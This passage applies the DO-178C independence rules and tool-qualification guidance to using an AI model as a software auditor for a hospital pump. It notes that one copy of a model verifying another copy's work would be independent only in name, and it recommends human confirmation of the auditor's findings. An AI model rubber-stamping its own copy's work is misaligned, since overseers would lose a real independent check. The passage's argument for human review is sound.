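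DO-178C requires independence for some of its objectives, how many depending on how critical the software is. Rapita Systems explains that independence means the people who verify an item are not the people who developed it. The rule was written for people, and if one copy of an AI model verified what another copy had developed, they would meet it only in name.

An AI auditor would also need to be shown to be dependable. NASA notes that developers generally have to qualify software tools that help create certification evidence, which means showing that the tools can be trusted. For the most demanding levels of qualification, EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the standards jointly with an American one, advises that a tool's developers should not write its test cases. Similarly, an AI company should not be the only one to test its own auditor. The hospital would also need new tests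 whenever the company replaced the model. It could avoid much of this work by using the auditor only to find faults, which people then confirm, and never accepting its approval in place of a review.

Under the aviation definition, a second engineer at the pump's supplier could count as an independent reviewer. The hospital should ask for more, because everyone at the supplier has an interest in selling the pump and may never have seen it used on a ward.
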